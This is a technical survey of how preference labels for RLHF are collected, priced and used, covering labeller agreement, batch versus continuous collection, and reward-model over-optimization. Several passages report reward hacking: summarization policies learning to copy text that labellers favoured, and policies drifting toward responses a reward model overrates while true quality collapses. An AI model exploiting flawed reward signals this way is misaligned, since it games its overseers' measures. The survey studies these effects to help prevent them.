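InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. When the developers shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because each response appeared in many separate updates. Putting all the pairs for a prompt into the same update solved the problem and saved computation. Because one ranking can produce many overlapping pairs, label counts from different projects are hard to compare. InstructGPT's reward data covered 33,000 prompts, which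 could yield between 198,000 and 1.2 million pairs before removing ties.

### How much labellers agree

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT after testing how well they recognised harmful content and handled sensitive subjects. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 73% of the time on two-way comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Bai and colleagues checked their labellers' writing but not their choices, and later found that the labellers agreed with researchers only about 63% of the time. Early in that project, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, so the reward model learned largely from the preferences of a small group.

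One remedy is to have several people answer each question. In part of the data from Stiennon and colleagues, taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers still usually collected only one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs. They also tried removing low-confidence labels and labellers who often disagreed with the researchers. Neither helped the reward model, and filtering generally made it less accurate. Noisy labels therefore still seem useful, at least when the labellers understand the task.

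### One batch, rounds or continuous collection

The three schedules differ in how quickly labellers have to work. A single batch collected before training can take as long as it needs. When collection happens in rounds, the policy stays fixed while people label its responses, so each batch can take days. With continuous collection, the policy keeps training while people label its recent responses, so any delay means the labels are for responses from an older policy.

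Ziegler and colleagues compared collecting preferences in one batch with collecting them continuously, using human labellers and a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In two style tasks, the model continued a passage of fiction in either a positive or a vividly descriptive way. In two summarization tasks, it summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For the offline policies, the labellers saw only responses from the original model.

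The online runs followed a formula for the number of labels that had to be ready before training episode n, where an episode is one prompt and one response:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · ( 1 − (1 − n/T)² )

N₀ is the number of labels collected before training, N is the total, and T is the length of the run, two million episodes. The formula requires 44% of the remaining N − N₀ labels by a quarter of the way through the run, 75% by halfway and 94% by three quarters. Like the schedule that Christiano and colleagues used for games, it places most labels early, when the policy is moving away from its starting point. Setting N₀ equal to N gives the offline case.

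If the labellers fell behind the formula, policy training stopped until they caught up. To keep these pauses short, the program sent out new questions early enough that labellers always had at least 1,000 waiting. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times, at equal intervals in the number of labels. Because labels arrived faster at the beginning, about half of these updates fell in the first 30% of training. Each time, they started again from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far.

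To measure progress, the researchers had people compare two responses from the current policy with two from the original model at a constant rate, and added these answers to the training data. To measure quality, they gave 5% of the questions to five different labellers each. The published label counts include these repeats, so 60,000 labels correspond to about 50,000 different questions.

### What the 2019 comparison found

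On the style tasks, extra labels and fresh labels made almost no difference. The final evaluations used 1,024 passages, with three labellers voting on each, so chance in which passages were sampled could shift the results by about three points either way.

| Comparison | Positive tone | Vivid description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 offline labels vs. the original model | 88–12 | 86–14 |
| 5,000 offline labels vs. 20,000 offline labels | 48–52 | 47–53 |
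| 5,000 offline labels vs. 5,000 online labels | 50–50 | 48–52 |

For summarization, by contrast, labellers preferred the online policy to the offline one. Ziegler and colleagues report a 71% preference on TL;DR in their introduction but 64% in their results table, with 60,000 labels for each policy. The corresponding figure for news articles is 65%. The researchers also noticed that the offline policy's Reddit summaries were often inaccurate.

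Even the lower figures show an advantage for online labels, but each comes from a single pair of training runs. In the same table, labellers preferred a TL;DR policy trained on 30,000 online labels to one trained on 60,000, by 60% to 40%. The extra labels are unlikely to have made the policy that much worse, so chance variation between training runs can probably shift a result by ten points or more. The online advantage was 14 to 15 points above an even split. It appeared on both datasets, which makes it more credible, but its size is uncertain. Policies trained on online labels also scored higher on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a human-written summary, by three points on news and about 0.1 on TL;DR. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the gap on news may be largely noise.

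They suggest that the style tasks behaved differently because they needed so little data. Another reason may be that the original model could already write a cheerful sentence, so people had good examples to choose from. Its summaries were accurate in only 6 of 30 cases on each dataset, so many offline questions may have included no good summary. The early Pong clips similarly contained few examples of scoring.

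Another problem is that the labellers rewarded copying, and the online policies learned to do it. On TL;DR, 71% of the sentences the policies wrote came directly from the post, and on news, 98% came directly from the article. Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% on news, but they liked summaries from a program that copied the first three sentences even more. The researchers, however, thought the human-written summaries captured the main message better.

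The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying the source is an easy way for a summary to be accurate. Checking for copying is also much faster than checking facts. Labellers recruited in the same way judged the final policies, so the 64% shows that online labels led to summaries these labellers preferred, not that the researchers would have judged them better. If labellers take shortcuts, such as treating copying as a sign of accuracy, collecting more of their judgments during training may just help the policy learn those shortcuts.

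The agreement figures fit this explanation. The researchers agreed with one another on 60% of four-way choices, well above the figures for hired labellers. According to an appendix table, researchers and hired labellers agreed 44% of the time on positive tone and 38% on TL;DR, while hired labellers agreed with one another 38% of the time on positive tone and 46% on TL;DR. The main text gives 38% and 46% as the researcher–labeller figures, apparently by mistake. On TL;DR, labellers therefore agreed more with one another than with the researchers, as they would if they shared a shortcut.

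### Why continuous collection was hard to run

Ziegler and colleagues found that a continuous system was much more complicated than its parts. Data collection, reward training and policy training ran at the same time, so an error in one could break the whole run. The researchers often had to switch to offline training to debug a component, then switch back.

Online collection affected quality control most. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports a typical delay of about 30 minutes between generating a response and receiving its label. Scale AI, which supplied the labellers, checked their work by mixing in test questions on which several trusted labellers had agreed. These questions used responses from the original model. As the policy changed, its responses looked less like those in the test questions, so labellers could in principle tell which answers counted towards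 their rating. By the time Scale identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have been trained on that person's answers. The researchers often noticed a fall in quality only after a run had finished.

The offline labels also came through this fast system, because the researchers had expected to need online collection. This makes the comparison a fairer test of fresh responses, but it leaves out the time to check labels, which is one of the main practical advantages of offline collection. An offline project with careful quality control might have done better against the online policies than this one did.

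In one run, a coding error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The policy kept writing fluent text but was now trained to get the lowest ratings. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out after training had finished. They suggest letting any labeller stop a run, just as workers on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line.

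"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" recommended collecting labels in batches in future work. The policy stays fixed during each batch, so developers have time to check the labellers' work and can test the reward model separately before using it. Human labels are few enough that retraining from scratch after each batch takes little compute.

### From occasional batches to weekly rounds

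Stiennon and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the 2019 project, followed this advice. They alternated between sending labellers large batches of pairs and retraining on everything collected so far. They called this schedule "offline", although labellers saw responses from new policies as the project went on. They also trained their labellers more closely, with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. On one set of pairs, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among researchers.

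The resulting policies copied much less, and people preferred the larger one's summaries to the human-written ones even after adjusting for length. But Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models, gave labellers more help and started from a policy that had already learned to imitate human summaries, so these results don't show that batches work better than continuous collection.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports four successive reward models, trained on about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 comparisons. The team had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from. Only about 23% of the final set included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and more than half used only human-written summaries and the output of early supervised models. InstructGPT's developers could also repeat the cycle of labelling and training, but their data had a similar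 balance, with most comparisons coming from supervised models and some from policies trained by reinforcement learning.

Bai and colleagues collected preferences regularly during training. They first collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons on an initial model, then 52,000 on responses selected by a reward model. In the final phase, they collected another 22,000 while updating the policy weekly. They worried that reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so they deployed several versions at once.

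The reward model became less reliable at high scores, where it had few examples. Responses from new policies trained to earn high scores were meant to fill that gap. These responses were harder to tell apart. The final reward model correctly predicted 74% of choices on pairs from the initial model, 70% on pairs selected by a reward model, and 67% on pairs from the weekly policies.

To test whether the new data helped, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons each. One policy used only comparisons collected with the initial model, while the other used about 15,000 from each of the three phases of collection. Labellers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, and the amount of data does not explain this because it was about the same for both.

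This is better evidence than a comparison of the project's early and late models, which also differed in training settings and amount of data, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of weekly collection. Two thirds of the mixture came from improved responses, but only one third came from the weekly policies, and a single round of responses selected by a reward model might have produced much of the gain. Bai and colleagues also think their labellers probably improved during the project, which would favour the later data.

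Meta collected far more. For *Llama 2*, annotators produced 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches:

| Batch | Comparisons | Average response length (tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5,561 | 159 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 183 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 210 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 259 |

The last three batches contain 45% of all the comparisons, whereas the 2019 schedule placed most labels early. The batches grew because of hiring and because annotators became faster with practice, so the growth isn't evidence that late labels are more valuable.

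Meta trained five versions of the chat model, and before each new version it collected preference labels on responses from the latest one. Meta explains that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy starts writing text unlike the text the reward model was trained on. It also kept public preference datasets in the reward model's training data because it had seen no harm from them.

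As the model improved, annotators increasingly rated the two responses as nearly equal. Such labels are much less predictable. The final helpfulness reward model matched annotators' choices on 81% of pairs rated "significantly better", but on only 55% of pairs rated "negligibly better or unsure". A later batch can therefore contain both more relevant text and noisier labels. The batches can't show which effect is stronger, because the prompts, annotators and models all changed together.

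Updating the policy using only recent responses caused a different problem, the loss of earlier abilities. Meta trained the third version of its model only on the best responses from the second, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Later versions also trained on the best responses from earlier ones, which reduced these losses in ability.

Meta repeated the process in six rounds for its next models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes collecting new preference labels in each round, with two different models answering each prompt. The two models could differ in training data and method. For example, one might be stronger at programming. For some prompts, the data also includes an edited response ranked above both originals.

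The reward model was trained on all the labels available at the time, but DPO used only the latest batches. A likely reason is that a reward model benefits from training on both good and bad text from many sources, whereas DPO changes the policy's probabilities for the exact responses in the data. The current policy may hardly ever write the older responses.

### What developers disclose now

Much less information is available about newer models. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched five companies' public documents on six model families, including GPT-5 and Claude 4, for answers to ten questions about alignment goals and data. Early projects described their labelling in some detail, but later documents focus more on test results and new abilities.

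OpenAI mentioned collecting additional human comparisons for GPT-4 and adding synthetic ones about a type of factual error. Chalkidis found no information on the number of comparisons or how OpenAI chose prompts and labellers, for GPT-4 or for later OpenAI models up to GPT-5.

Anthropic has disclosed that it still collects preferences from people. According to its Claude 3 documentation, its data workers' tasks include choosing preferred outputs, and the Claude 4 documentation contains a similar statement. Anthropic also uses feedback from AI models that follow a written set of principles. According to Chalkidis, it disclosed no figures for the scale of human feedback in Claude 2 or later models. Google described human raters comparing responses for the first Gemini models, but gave few details of how it selected or trained the raters.

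The survey's ten questions don't cover how often a company repeats its collection or whether labellers see responses from the latest policy. Its findings therefore support a conclusion about missing label counts and labeller details, but not about collection schedules. Meta's account of Llama 3 covers both points, but it dates from 2024 and describes only one company.

Statements about 2026 models leave the same questions open. In a September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to improvements in several areas, including "our grading during reinforcement learning". That phrase could refer to grading by people, models or programs. OpenAI's public summary of the model's training content, prepared under the EU AI Act, lists public data, data from partners, synthetic data and human-generated text. These categories are too broad to distinguish a preference label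 from an ordinary web page.

Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5 has a section on crowd workers, which suggests that people still contribute to its models in some way. The heading alone doesn't show whether they compare responses, and the section shares a page with the one on training data, which leaves little room for detail. None of these statements shows whether OpenAI or Anthropic now collects human preferences once, in rounds or continuously.

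## What human comparisons cost and what a budget buys

Most of the cost of a preference label is paying for the annotator's time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a project at the AI company Skywork in which fewer than 20 trained annotators compared pairs of responses. Each judgment took between 10 seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay, so the cost estimate may be a little low.

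Simpler tasks cost less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), having crowd workers check 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech cost $416, or about eight cents each. A quarter of that was the platform's fee. The workers earned £9 an hour, so each comment took up 19 seconds of paid time. At the same wage and fee, a five-minute comparison would cost about $1.33.

Longer examples take longer to compare because the labeller has to read the prompt and both responses. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) reports that examples in HelpSteer3, a public dataset from 2025, average 1,052 tokens, compared with 180 in the dataset Anthropic released in 2022. At 250 words a minute, an average example takes about three minutes to read in HelpSteer3 and about half a minute in Anthropic's dataset.

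Other prices in the literature are reused from older estimates. Banerjee and colleagues assume $1.30 per human comparison, a figure they get by dividing the cost of a 2022 project by its number of examples. People in that project tried to provoke harmful responses, which is a different task from comparing responses. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) takes $0.50 to $1.00 per example from a 2021 paper, and the blog post *The Economics of Alignment* takes $0.67 from a 2024 one. The Skywork range comes from only one team, but it is for actual comparisons.

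Expert comparisons cost more, though few prices are public. Digital Divide Data, a company that sells labelling, quotes well under a dollar to several dollars for a general comparison, but says only that medical, legal or financial ones cost "substantially more". If a doctor charged $100 an hour and needed ten minutes to check two answers, the label would cost $17, as much as 24 of Skywork's most expensive labels. Even buyers with enough money may not find experts at short notice. Lambert writes that they have to book labellers for mathematics and coding weeks ahead.

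Quality checks raise the cost of annotation. *MM-RLHF* (2025), which presents a dataset for models that also handle images, used eight experts to support more than 50 annotators, who redid low-quality labels. More careful annotation can be worth the extra money. When Skywork's annotators cleaned up existing data after seeing only the conversation and two responses, the resulting reward model's average benchmark score rose from 71.0 to 71.4. It rose to 72.1 when they also had notes on what a good response needed, and to 74.2 when they also had search engines, AI assistants and a strict protocol.

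### Several responses to one prompt

Asking annotators to rank several responses to the same prompt spreads the time spent reading that prompt over several comparisons. For example, the prompt might take 60 seconds to read and each response 30.

| Responses ranked | Reading time | Pairs | Time per pair | Maximum information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 120 s | 1 | 120 s | 1 bit |
| 4 | 180 s | 6 | 30 s | 4.6 bits |
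| 9 | 330 s | 36 | 9 s | 18.5 bits |

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Nine responses have 9! = 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking of them can carry at most log₂(362,880) ≈ 18.5 bits, about half the 36 bits that 36 independent comparisons could carry. The ranking carries less because some of its comparisons follow from others. If A ranks above B and B above C, comparing A with C adds no information.

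A single ranking mistake can also mislabel several pairs. If a labeller overlooks a false statement in the worst of nine responses and ranks that response first, all eight pairs containing it are wrong. All 36 pairs also concern the same prompt, so they provide little information about other requests. The table does not include the time labellers spend going back and forth between nine texts.

Advice on this choice conflicts. OpenTrain's *How to scope an RLHF data program*, a labelling company's guide, recommends getting more information from each prompt before adding prompts. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, recommend collecting diverse prompts first. They trained reward models on solutions to mathematics problems, varying the number of problems up to 11,000 and the number of solutions to each up to 40. For the same total number of solutions, using more problems worked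 better than using more solutions per problem.

That test used solutions marked right or wrong instead of human preferences, and it held the number of examples fixed rather than the cost. In the table above, ranking nine responses takes 330 seconds, which is less time than comparing three separate pairs. Rankings are therefore most attractive when prompts are long, but ranking many responses to only a few prompts may produce a reward model that works only on similar prompts.

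### What a noisy label is worth

A label is also worth less if it might be wrong. Suppose one response in each pair is truly better, either is equally likely to be, and the labeller picks it with probability p, making independent errors. The label then carries at most

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the label. It is zero if the labeller is always right and one bit if the labeller guesses at random.

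| Chance of a correct label | Information | Labels needed to match one 90% label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 1 |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 1.9 |
| 73% | 0.16 bits | 3.3 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 18 |

As labellers become less accurate, the information in each label falls much faster than their accuracy. Near 50% accuracy, information is roughly proportional to the square of the margin above 50%, so a labeller with half the margin provides a quarter of the information. A $0.10 label that is right 60% of the time costs $3.44 per bit, while a $0.50 label that is right 90% of the time costs $0.94 per bit. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, which would put those datasets below the table's 80% row.

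The same formula can be used to compare repeated labels with labels on new pairs. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three labels, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If the researchers were right, a single label carried 0.14 bits and the majority vote 0.22. Three labels on three different pairs would carry 0.43 bits, nearly twice as much for the same labelling money, but would require generating three times as many pairs. This supports the team's decision to collect mostly one label per pair. If the labellers' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have reached 81% agreement, so the labellers probably shared some mistakes.

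Agreement between labellers differs from accuracy. If two labellers are each right with probability p, independently of each other, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers would then mean that each was right about 84% of the time, so a label would carry 0.36 bits, rather than the 0.16 bits it would carry if 73% were the accuracy. Shared mistakes lower these estimates, because labellers who make the same error still agree.

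The calculation also assumes that every pair has a right answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60–40 split can mean that two responses are almost equally good, which is useful for a reward model to learn. OpenTrain points out that people agree only 60% to 70% of the time on some test sets, so low agreement may come from the task rather than careless work. A small pilot with repeated labels can help identify the cause before the team spends the rest of its budget.

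### Paying for 20,000 labels

In offline collection, the team spends its budget before seeing the trained policy's mistakes. If the policy later learns to pad its answers or invent sources, the team has no money left to collect comparisons of those responses. But annotators don't have to be available during training, and the team can reuse the labels to train several reward models, compare methods on identical data and look for errors.

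*Skywork-Reward-V2* reused data on a large scale. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million existing preference pairs from public sources and used two reward models, one trained only on human-verified labels, to help decide which labels to keep and which to reverse. When people checked random samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels kept and 92% of those reversed. However, Lambert warns that standard contracts with labelling companies often forbid buyers to publish what they make with the data, which can limit sharing.

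Collecting labels in rounds lets a team react to the policy's mistakes, but the team has to generate new responses and retrain between rounds. For example, a team might buy 20,000 labels at $0.70 each, the top of the Skywork range, and collect 2,500 a week, the middle of the Skywork team's output. This example assumes that each pause for retraining and testing lasts one week and that the team still pays its labellers during the pauses.

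| | All at once | Four rounds of 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| Labelling time | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Pauses between rounds | None | 3 weeks |
| Pay during pauses | None | $5,250 |
| Total | $14,000 | $19,250 |
| Unspent when the first new policy is ready | $0 | $14,000 |

The last figure applies to a team that has set aside the full $19,250 and has already paid for the first pause. If the team had only $14,000 in total, it could buy 12,500 labels after paying for three idle weeks. The four rounds would then be justified only if an average label was worth at least 1.6 times as much as one collected at the start. A team could avoid the idle time by giving labellers other work or having them keep labelling responses from the previous policy.

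Retraining the reward model from scratch after each round means processing 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and then 20,000 labels, or 50,000 in total. For small models, the added expense is minor. *Balancing the Budget* puts the cost of fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 short examples at about $1.75. Reinforcement learning on a large model costs far more. Asghari and colleagues note that shorter rounds improve results but become computationally demanding. Their rounds contain 25,600 labels each, so a budget of 20,000 labels would run out before the first update.

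Buying labels from a company also ties the buyer to a delivery schedule. Lambert describes a typical small contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Buyers use the first weeks to refine the instructions and expect to throw away a larger share of those batches than of later ones. They hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Deliveries continue even if the buyer's training system isn't ready, so labellers may spend the last weeks judging responses from a model the team doesn't trust.

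Revising the instructions causes trouble under any schedule, because old and new labels may reward different things. In early experiments that they call under-studied, Liu and colleagues found that reward models trained on opposing preferences tended to rely on superficial features such as formatting. Collecting labels in rounds limits the loss. A team that finds a serious flaw in its instructions after 5,000 labels loses $3,500 instead of $14,000, although a pilot gives an offline project much of the same protection.

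### What more labels add

In theory, buying more labels brings diminishing returns. In the standard analysis that Mukherjee and colleagues use, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the bound on the error in the estimated reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N for N labels. Halving the bound takes four times as many labels, so a team that has spent $14,000 would need to spend another $42,000. Training separate reward models for different groups also reduces N. If a group with different preferences supplies 5% of 20,000 labels, its model has 1,000 labels and an error bound about 4.5 times as large as that of a model trained on all 20,000.

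Experiments with language models show a less regular pattern. Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on different numbers of human summarization labels from the data of Stiennon and colleagues. An AI judge then compared the model's summaries with reference summaries:

| Human labels | Cost at $1.30 each | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
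| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

The first few hundred labels made the model worse, and it took about 6,000 to get back to where it started. The last 2,000 labels cost $2,600 and added one point, which could be chance because there were only two training runs per setting. The early drop may come mostly from the step before DPO, when the researchers trained the model to imitate the preferred summaries. Imitating a few hundred examples can damage an ability the model already has. The two other models, which could hardly summarize at the start, showed no such drop.

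The number of useful labels also depends on the task. On Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, 20,000 labels did no better than 5,000. Label quality matters at much larger scales as well. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to Skywork's starting dataset gave almost no improvement. About 290,000 checked pairs, however, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

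Hou and colleagues didn't vary the number of human preference labels in *Does RLHF Scale?*, though Asghari and colleagues cite it as evidence that RLHF gains little even from much more preference data. Hou and colleagues trained a policy on more than 200,000 prompts with fixed reward models. The policy's scores from the reward model kept rising, while its results on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly at first and then levelled off. In their separate test of reward models, more data helped.

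*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also studies the data used to train the policy. Raising the share of newly collected data from 10% to 20% or 50% lowered performance, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good prompts. Both results suggest that running more prompts through the same reward model would help little, but they don't show that another 10,000 human labels would be wasted.

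### AI labels in place of human ones

AI models can judge pairs for much less money. Banerjee and colleagues paid about one cent per pair for general requests and two cents for summaries, including the cost of writing the text. Nearly all of this went on judging, because the labelling model judged each pair 32 times. The cost varies widely between models. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro and at most $0.0025 for a model running on the researchers' own hardware. The GPT-5.2 Pro estimate is close to the £0.41 it cost to have three crowd workers label the same example.

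Banerjee and colleagues compared what the same money buys in human and AI-labelled data by training three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on one or the other. At budgets up to $1,000, models trained on AI-labelled data did at least as well as those trained on any of the human datasets. On general requests, two of the three models did better with $13,000 of human data than their best versions trained on AI-labelled data, but none did on summaries. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, won 59% of comparisons when trained on human data and 72% when trained on AI-labelled data. Splitting $13,000 between the two kinds of data gave it a win rate of 52% to 56%.

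These results depend heavily on the assumed price of $1.30 per human label. The researchers checked prices from $1.00 to $1.60, all above the Skywork range. At $0.10 each, the 10,000 human labels that gave the best results on general requests for two models would have cost $1,000, the same as the largest AI-labelled dataset. At $0.70 each, they would have cost $7,000, and AI labels would still have a clear advantage on small budgets.

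The summaries in the AI-labelled data also came from a much newer model, and the trained models learned to imitate the preferred ones, so better text rather than the labels may explain part of the gain. An AI judge decided the winners. On general requests, it agreed with two of the researchers 72% and 76% of the time, while they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other 60% of the time. Each figure comes from only 50 comparisons, so the margin of error is about 12 points either way.

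A rule of thumb in a chapter summary from the publisher Manning is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Random errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate. But if a judge systematically favours long answers, each additional label strengthens the reward model's bias toward length. Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't help, because it makes the same mistake each time. The labelling model in *Human or Synthetic?* gave the same verdict in about nine votes out of ten, but this consistency doesn't show that people would agree with it.

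Human labellers have systematic biases. Lambert lists preferences for flattery, long answers and particular formatting, and the labellers in Ziegler and colleagues' study rewarded copying. An AI judge that learned from human preferences can inherit such biases and apply them to millions of pairs.

Combining the two kinds of labels may work better than choosing one. Liu and colleagues measured how often different methods reproduced their carefully checked human labels:

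| Method | Objective questions | Matters of taste |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| AI with human guidance and similar labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The checked labels came from people who could use search engines and AI assistants, so the comparison somewhat favours the combined methods. But the effect on reward models was similar. After eight rounds of cleaning the data, the version with human guidance averaged 83.0, compared with 74.5 without it. The AI judges date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may need less help. Liu and colleagues already found AI with tools more efficient and reliable than ordinary annotators on mathematics and code.

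Lambert writes that AI preference labels perform comparably to human ones in academic work, yet leading companies still treat their human labels as a competitive advantage. Both can be true if AI labels are good enough for most pairs and human labels matter most for the difficult ones.

Liu and colleagues suggest a way to divide $50,000, assuming that a human label costs $0.50, an AI label guided by human examples costs $0.05 and an automatic check of an existing label costs $0.01. They would spend $25,000 on 50,000 human labels and the rest on 500,000 guided AI labels plus several million checks, but the guided labels alone would cost $25,000, leaving nothing for the checks. At these prices, $50,000 could instead buy 50,000 human labels, 300,000 guided AI labels and one million automatic checks.

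## What happens when the policy leaves the labelled data

The Pong experiments showed that labels collected before training become less useful once the policy changes. They are no less accurate, but they compare behaviour that the policy no longer produces. An example with three possible responses shows that this can do serious damage, and that a little more information would prevent it.

### A bad response that nobody labelled

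Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses:

| Response | True reward | Reward model's score | Reference policy writes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 49% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 49% |
| C | −2 | 3 | 2% |

Labellers compared A with B often enough for the reward model to score both correctly. C never appeared in a labelled pair, which is unsurprising because only 4% of pairs from the reference policy contain it and most projects label only a few pairs per prompt. The reward model extrapolated C's score of 3 from other text. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar mistake in practice, where a reward model learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

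Before training, the policy's average true reward is 0.49 × 1 − 0.02 × 2 = 0.45. With β = 0.5, multiplying each reference probability by exp(score/β) gives 0.49 for A, 3.62 for B and 8.07 for C. After rescaling these to sum to 1, the trained policy writes A 4% of the time, B 30% and C 66%. Its average true reward falls to −1.03. With the correct score for C, it would have risen to 0.88.

| β | Policy writes C | Average score | True value | True value with correct scores |
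| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3.5 | 4% | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 18% | 1.14 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 66% | 2.28 | −1.03 | 0.88 |

Weakening the penalty leads to over-optimization: the average score keeps rising, while the true value rises a little and then collapses. With β = 2, the penalty prevents both the collapse and any improvement. No choice of β raises the true value above 0.47, because the penalty limits B as well as C.

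One comparison of B with C would probably help, whereas more comparisons of A with B would not. The reward model gives C an 88% chance of beating B, but a person following the true rewards would choose B 95% of the time. If the person does choose B, the training step is proportional to 0.88, compared with 0.27 for another label confirming that B beats A. C's new score then depends on how much the reward model changes in response to the label. With β = 0.5, lowering the score from 3 to 2 raises the policy's true value to 0.28. A score of 1 gives 0.78, and a score of 0 gives 0.87, almost as good as the correct score of −2. It is therefore enough for the reward model to score C no higher than the alternatives, even if that score is still too high.

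The trained policy is a much better source of such comparisons. About 45% of its pairs compare C with A or B, while only 4% of the reference policy's pairs do. Another 44% of the trained policy's pairs compare C with itself and provide no information, so it is better to collect the labels before the policy always writes C. In a real reward model, one label among thousands would change C's score less than it does here, but it would also change the scores of similar responses to other prompts.

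### Measuring over-optimization

Tracing the full rise and fall of true quality takes far more judgments than a project can usually buy from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a simulated labeller. This was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which supplied 100,000 comparisons and served as the "gold" measure of quality. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized against the smaller models using either reinforcement learning with PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

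Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score, measured from its starting level, followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d)

The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes the damage that builds up with distance. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 (a divergence of about 6), then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000 (a divergence of about 10).

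They also varied the number of labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but going through the same labels four times instead of once made no difference.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways a reward model's errors reduce the gain. The first is ordinary noise, where each score is the true reward plus an independent error, so the highest-scoring responses are partly just lucky. When the true reward and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any increase in score is real. True quality still rises, so this noise can't explain why it would fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the second, which is error on responses outside the reward model's training data. For example,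 if longer answers were always better among the labelled responses, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. It only made training settle closer to that policy, much like stopping early. In the three-response example, changing β likewise only moves the policy along one curve. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the training settings.

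DPO also over-optimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to the win rates of policies trained with DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4 as the judge. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the divergence. Correcting for response length changed the tradeoff between divergence and win rate, but it did not stop over-optimization and may have made it worse.

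Neither of these studies gives a clear rule for how the achievable gain depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. For M comparisons and a permitted divergence K, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

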